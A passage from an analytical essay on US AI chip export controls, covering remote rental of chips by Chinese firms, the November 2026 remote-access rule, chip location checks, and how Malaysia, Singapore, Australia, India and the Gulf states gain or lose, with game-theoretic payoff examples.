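A Chinese company can also use a restricted chip without importing it, by renting time on one in a foreign data centre. The company sends its data there and gets back a trained model or an answer. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

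The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put cloud computing outside the export rules in a January 2009 opinion and reaffirmed this in 2014. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates the licence requirement for supplying advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to November 2023. From then on, an exporter needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, but on Wiley's reading a Malaysian owner could rent the same chips to the same Chinese company without one.

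Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent are even rougher than those for smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is the compute American-owned clouds have left after American AI laboratories take their share, which is the most Chinese companies could rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, mostly from domestic and rented chips. Renting may therefore have weakened the controls more than smuggling did, even though it was mostly legal.

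### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) turned large rentals into something that needs a licence. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 H200s provide. The rule's other main terms are:

- Officials consider each application case by case, without a presumption of denial.
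- Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a user sees, are exempt from the remote-access requirement.
- The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. American-owned buyers escape it only if the exporter files reports, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.
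- Chip factories such as TSMC's must assume that certain advanced designs are for restricted data-centre chips, and designers in countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

Reports differ on the date because the rule came out in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security dated its press release 15 November and filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, the date Johnson gives for the announcement. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, although TechSpot wrote on 18 November that it had taken effect immediately. Morrison Foerster says the bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and that some shipments already on their way get a 30-day grace period.

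Large rentals should be easier to police than smuggling, since a data centre stays in one place and its operator keeps billing records. The exemption for recommender systems will be harder to enforce, because the same chips can also train language models and an inspector would need to know what they are running.

The bureau may also be a reluctant enforcer. It said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it through. In the inspection example, if the enforcer puts the harm from a missed diversion at 25 instead of 50, the share of diverted shipments doubles to one in five.

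Early reactions suggest that large companies are taking the rule seriously. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Companies like these have far more to lose than a front company does. The bureau has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

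Some rentals remain legal. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company may build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because the chips never leave the country. Data centres below the threshold can also serve Chinese customers without a licence, unless they are linked to others that take the total above it. These smaller data centres can run many finished models, but training a large one usually requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, but Kimi K3 is at least 200 times that size.

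The rule could also encourage smuggling. Chinese companies that lose their rented compute will probably pay more for diverted chips, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell the chips they have.

### What location checks can detect

Inspectors could find diverted chips more easily if the chips reported their location, which the Chip Security Act might require. Ansari considers one form of tracking feasible in the near term. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is more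 than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China.

The method needs only software on chips that already have a secure area for such tasks, as the H100 does. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up a network of several dozen servers and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, which even the bureau's 2024 budget could easily have covered.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow one could mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. The timing has to be very precise when a chip is near a border. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, in a warehouse or out of order, so someone still has to check in person.

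Location checks would help most by narrowing down where inspectors need to look. Suppose restricted chips are in 1,000 data centres and inspectors can visit 100 a year. If they choose at random, a data centre that has diverted its chips has a 10% chance of a visit, which is below the one-in-six threshold. If the checks clear 900 data centres, inspectors can visit the other 100. Regular checks would also have shown much sooner whether Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors were in the right place.

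Location checks would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already brought into China, because their owners can keep them offline or refuse to install the software. The checks also can't detect remote rental, since a chip in Malaysia passes even if all its users are in Beijing.

Engineers could go further and design chips that stop working when they can't confirm their location. A diverted chip would then be worth little to its buyer, and the premium that tempts smugglers would shrink. Ansari thinks this still needs research and expects many governments to reject it, because whoever controlled the shutoff could use it against them too.

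## What third countries gain when either power restricts or holds back

A data centre in Malaysia can rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that isn't allowed to install them in China. Restrictions between the United States and China create opportunities like this for other countries, and a decision by either power to slow its own AI development might also create them.

| What the two powers do | Who can gain | How |
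|---|---|---|
| Washington restricts chips | Hosts of data centres, rival suppliers | They rent or sell to Chinese customers whom American exporters can't serve |
| Beijing restricts minerals | Miners and refiners elsewhere | High prices and government money make new plants worth building |
| Either slows its own AI | Developers close behind | They keep going while the leader waits |
| Both compete for partners | Large buyers | They can play one offer against the other |

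### Data centres for customers who can't import chips

Malaysia has probably gained the most from hosting data centres. It approved 385.7 billion ringgit (about $92 billion) of data-centre investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). In the first half of 2026, data centres and cloud services made up nearly 44% of all the investment the country approved.

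The chip controls explain only part of this. American cloud companies want data centres near their Asian users whatever happens to China. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites a former project manager in Shanghai who says operators reserved about half of some future capacity for Chinese clients. The totals also exaggerate what Malaysia keeps, because much of the cost of an AI data centre is for imported servers, and that money goes to Nvidia and TSMC. Malaysia gets the construction work, electricity sales, rents and taxes.

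Singapore gains more from trade in chips than from hosting them. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed about 18% of revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but less than 2% to shipments there. Many companies buy through a Singapore office and use the chips elsewhere. This brings the city financial and legal business, but it also makes Singapore a convenient place to set up a front company.

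Rival suppliers gain too, as European and Asian toolmakers did when their equipment sales to China rose after the American controls.

### Mines and refineries outside China

Chinese mineral controls help Australia in much the same way. On 20 October 2025, eleven days after Beijing announced its largest package of controls, the United States and Australia signed a critical minerals agreement. Each promised to invest at least $1 billion within six months, and they described a pipeline of projects worth $8.5 billion. The Australian company Lynas had started producing dysprosium oxide in May, a month after China began requiring export licenses for the metal. Lynas makes the oxide in Malaysia, so Malaysia can gain from both American and Chinese restrictions.

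Far more countries lose than gain when China withholds minerals, and even the gainers have to worry that the restrictions will end. Suppose a refinery costs 40 a year to finance. It earns 100 above its running costs in a year when China restricts exports, but only 10 in a year when China exports freely and prices fall. If r is the chance that China restricts in any given year, the refinery is worth building if

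100r + 10(1 − r) > 40,

which means r has to be above one third. If a government guarantees the refinery at least 30 in the bad years, r only has to be above one seventh.

Each extension of the US–China truce therefore makes a new refinery harder to finance unless a government takes on some of the risk. The Pentagon did this for the American miner MP Materials in July 2025 by guaranteeing it a minimum price for ten years. An Australian company without such a guarantee has to count on another dispute between Washington and Beijing for its investment to pay off.

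### Followers when the leaders slow down

If only the United States slowed its AI development, Chinese developers would be best placed to catch up. Third countries would matter mainly if both powers slowed down together.

Suppose a follower is 18 months behind and the leaders halve their speed. If the follower keeps its full speed, it gains half a month every month and catches up in three years. But followers learn from the leaders' published models and methods. If the follower manages only 60% of its usual speed without them, catching up takes 15 years.

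It would also need compute. Everyone other than China and the five largest American owners, including other American companies, had less than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that "middle powers" control neither the chips nor the models they need, so their options depend on American and Chinese trade policy. It uses the term for advanced economies, such as India, Japan and much of Europe, that don't build leading models.

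RAND's numbers give an idea of how capable a follower would have to be to spoil a mutual slowdown. Each power gets 60 if both race and 70 if both slow down, and AGI that somebody else built is worth 40 to it. If a third country has a chance t of getting there first during the slowdown, each power can expect

70(1 − t) + 40t = 70 − 30t.

This is better than racing as long as t is below one third, and no third country seems anywhere near that. The calculation assumes that the follower is careful. A reckless follower could bring back the danger that the two powers slowed down to avoid, but only if it were close to the frontier. The two powers would then gain nothing from slowing.

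### The AI Diffusion Rule

A country that only buys chips can still gain if both powers want it as a partner. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set the terms of this bargaining for the whole world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology", but also that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to achieve both aims by sorting countries into three groups.

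| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies and partners | Australia, Japan, the Netherlands | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle group | India, Singapore, Malaysia, the Gulf states | Small orders free, large ones capped |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia | Banned |

The favoured group had 18 members, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New AI Rule Aims to Prevent Misuse of US Technology* reports. Most of the detail concerned the middle group, and Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets it out:

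- A company could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100 chips a year without a licence.
- A country could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington.
- Large cloud providers that met strict security standards could go beyond these caps, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25% in the group as a whole.
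- Nobody could build the very largest data centres there, and exporters faced limits on sending abroad the weights of the most powerful closed models.

The small-order exemption had an obvious loophole, since thirty shell companies could together have collected 51,000 H100-equivalents in a year, more than a whole country's three-year cap. The favoured group was also oddly narrow, leaving out Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. India and Israel both complained. Carnegie wanted to keep the three groups but admit more allies, raise India's cap and tell middle-group countries that they could earn a place in the favoured group.

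In May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration instead announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, but Morrison Foerster found that officials never fully settled what it would be. Older licence requirements continued to apply to the Gulf and Central Asia. Other countries dealt with Washington one at a time until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded most of the old rule and began requiring licences for five more countries.

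Carnegie warned in May 2025 that controls on a few hotspots would push chip smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. Brazil's place on the November 2026 list fits that warning.

### What buyers can bargain for

The Gulf states benefited from country-by-country deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company's allowance was equivalent to more than 70,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap would have limited each country to 50,000 over three years.

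How much a buyer can demand depends on its alternative. Suppose American chips are worth 100 to a Gulf state, while Chinese ones are worth 60 and cost 30. Buying from China would leave the state 30 better off, so it will reject any American terms that cost it more than 70. But Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers at home. If Huawei has only a one-in-four chance of delivering, the alternative is worth 7.5 on average, and the state will accept American terms that cost it up to 92.5.

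The Gulf states' stronger leverage may come from their money, land and energy, which American companies want. Carnegie advised Washington to drive a hard bargain and make the Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. It also warned that dozens of separate negotiations would overwhelm the officials running them. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and G42.

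India offers a large market and many engineers. In late 2025 Google promised to invest $15 billion there over five years, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four. The companies may not carry out these pledges in full, and some of the money would have gone to India even without the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

### Goswami's three games

In Outlook Business' *The Great AI Gamble*, Arindam Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in India, used game theory to interpret the end of the Diffusion Rule. He describes the rule as a defection in a prisoner's dilemma over sharing technology, because the United States hoarded its advantages and pushed other countries to develop their own. In his view, rescinding it created a game of chicken, in which several countries choose between cooperating and competing aggressively, and all may suffer if they all compete. He sees India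 as facing a stag hunt, in which it can work with the United States for a large gain or rely on itself for a smaller but safer one.

The label fits India best. Goswami gives no payoffs, but these would match his description, with India's listed first.

| | US keeps supplying | US restricts |
|---|---|---|
| India relies on American chips | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| India relies on itself | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

India should rely on American chips if it thinks supplies are more likely than not to continue. The table is a stag hunt only because the United States also prefers to supply a cooperative India. If Washington could get a payoff of 5 by waiting until India was dependent and then restricting sales to extract concessions, restricting would be its best move whatever India did. India should then rely on itself. Goswami calls this danger India's "commitment problem", although Washington would have to make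 the commitment.

Goswami's step from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken is less rigorous. When a government rescinds a rule, it changes its own move, but the game stays the same unless the players now rank the outcomes differently. If the United States had been in a prisoner's dilemma, it should have kept the rule. It probably never ranked the outcomes that way for friendly countries, where its own companies wanted to sell. The risk that everyone suffers from competition doesn't show that the game is chicken, since a prisoner's dilemma carries the same risk. Goswami also calls the situation under the old rule a "coordination game", which is a third kind of game.

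He also describes the rule too broadly, as a limit on sharing training methods and research findings. According to Carnegie, it covers chips and model weights.

Some of his practical warnings have proved more accurate than the labels. He expected China to keep building its own chips whatever Washington did, and Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 in 2026 fits that. He also feared that looser rules would let traders reroute chips to China through neutral countries until Washington brought back broader controls. Washington brought them back in November 2026, about eighteen months after dropping the rule.

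### Whether these gains weaken the controls

A third country's profit from an export control weakens the control only if that country can supply what the control withholds. Profit alone therefore doesn't make restraint pointless, though people sometimes argue that it does. Google's data centres in India may be partly a result of the rivalry between the United States and China, but they don't supply China with any chips. If the two powers agreed to slow down, a third country could undo their agreement only by reaching the frontier of AI itself.

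Australia can gain by supplying the rare earths that China withholds, which weakens China's leverage. But new supply will come slowly, and the heavy rare earths that matter most for weapons will take longest. The Netherlands and Japan could also weaken American controls on chipmaking tools if they stopped cooperating.

Malaysia and Singapore can't make advanced chips, but they could pass on American computing power because Washington allowed the chips in. For some years this probably did a great deal to weaken the controls. But Washington can cut off a host country's supply much more easily than Beijing can stop an Australian mine, and it has now begun to do so.

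Third countries' profits can also create political pressure. If Nvidia's customers move to a foreign rival, Nvidia will complain to Congress about losing the business. This pressure depends on the rival having a comparable product, so such complaints carry more weight for older chipmaking tools than for the best AI chips.

### Neutrality, alignment and hedging

A country can stay neutral and do business with both powers, align with one of them, or hedge by dealing mostly with one while keeping an alternative. According to AI Frontiers, the right choice depends on what the great powers want. If both treat AI as a military secret, a middle power has to pick a patron and prove that it can guard the technology. If both mainly want to sell, it can balance between them. The choice is hardest if the United States guards its models while China offers its own cheaply, because a country that chose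 the Chinese models might later lack capabilities it turned out to need.

The payoffs below show why a reliable patron matters. A country gets the first if it keeps its access to American chips and the second if Washington cuts it off.

| Strategy | Access continues | Access ends | Expected payoff if Washington rewards loyalty | Expected payoff if access is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 8 | 1 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
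| Hedging | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Neutrality | 9 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The fourth column assumes that an aligned country has a 90% chance of keeping its access, a hedging one 60% and a neutral one 40%. Alignment is then clearly best. But if every country has a 50% chance, alignment does not make access more secure, and hedging is slightly better. An unpredictable Washington therefore gives its partners a reason to keep a Chinese or domestic alternative, even though it wants them not to.

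Australia, which has a minerals agreement and is one of the 18 favoured countries, is the clearest case of alignment. India hedges, as the Gulf states did before they moved closer to Washington in return for chips. Malaysia and Singapore came nearest to neutrality by serving customers from both powers, but they have since been helping the United States against smuggling. Malaysia was already working with Singapore and Washington three days before the November rule appeared (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*), but the rule still named both Malaysia and Singapore.

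### What the November rule has cost the hosts

Business in Malaysia slowed before the rule came out. Bankers quoted by Teoh on 13 November said that about half of financing deals for upcoming data centres there had stopped. Approvals had fallen even earlier. Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first half of 2026, or about 48 billion a quarter. Mustaffa's total for the first nine months is 123.5 billion, which leaves only about 28 billion for the third quarter. A few large projects can greatly change a quarterly figure, so the drop may not be a trend, but it is a reason not to attribute everything that followed to the rule.

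The reaction in November was quick all the same:

- On 17 November shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian data-centre stock, fell by as much as 19%, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).
- On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the American rules (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). Singapore was still reviewing them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).
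- On 24 November Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Malaysia told its data centres not to host or serve them.
- By 26 November banks had reportedly suspended $500 million of credit for a project linked to ByteDance (Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026)).

Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Nanos and colleagues add that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order.

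Nobody yet knows how much of this business the region has lost for good. The former project manager whom Mustaffa interviewed thinks up to half of the capacity operators have signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". He is one unnamed source, and he also says operators booked more electricity than they were sure to need to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might never have been built, whatever the rules were. Data centres that serve social media or online shopping should be less affected than those built for Chinese AI companies.

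The rule exempts American-owned buyers, but the exemption requires monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicts that the exemption will favour American cloud firms over other operators in Thailand. A host country could therefore keep many of its data centres while its own companies lose their share of the business. The Bureau of Industry and Security may also downgrade a host country's status under American export law if it tolerates evasion.

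Third countries may lose even the American-owned data centres. On 20 November, a day after the rule took effect, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and admitted that he hadn't yet told his officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm cited by Xinhua, estimates that the large American cloud companies could move only about 36% of their overseas capacity home, because they need to be near their users, obey local data laws and find enough electricity. The firm estimates that about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity is at risk.

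The tax would penalise the same American companies that the November rule exempts. Trump singled out a planned data centre in Finland, one of the 18 countries that the Diffusion Rule had left almost unrestricted, so close alignment with Washington doesn't protect a host country either.
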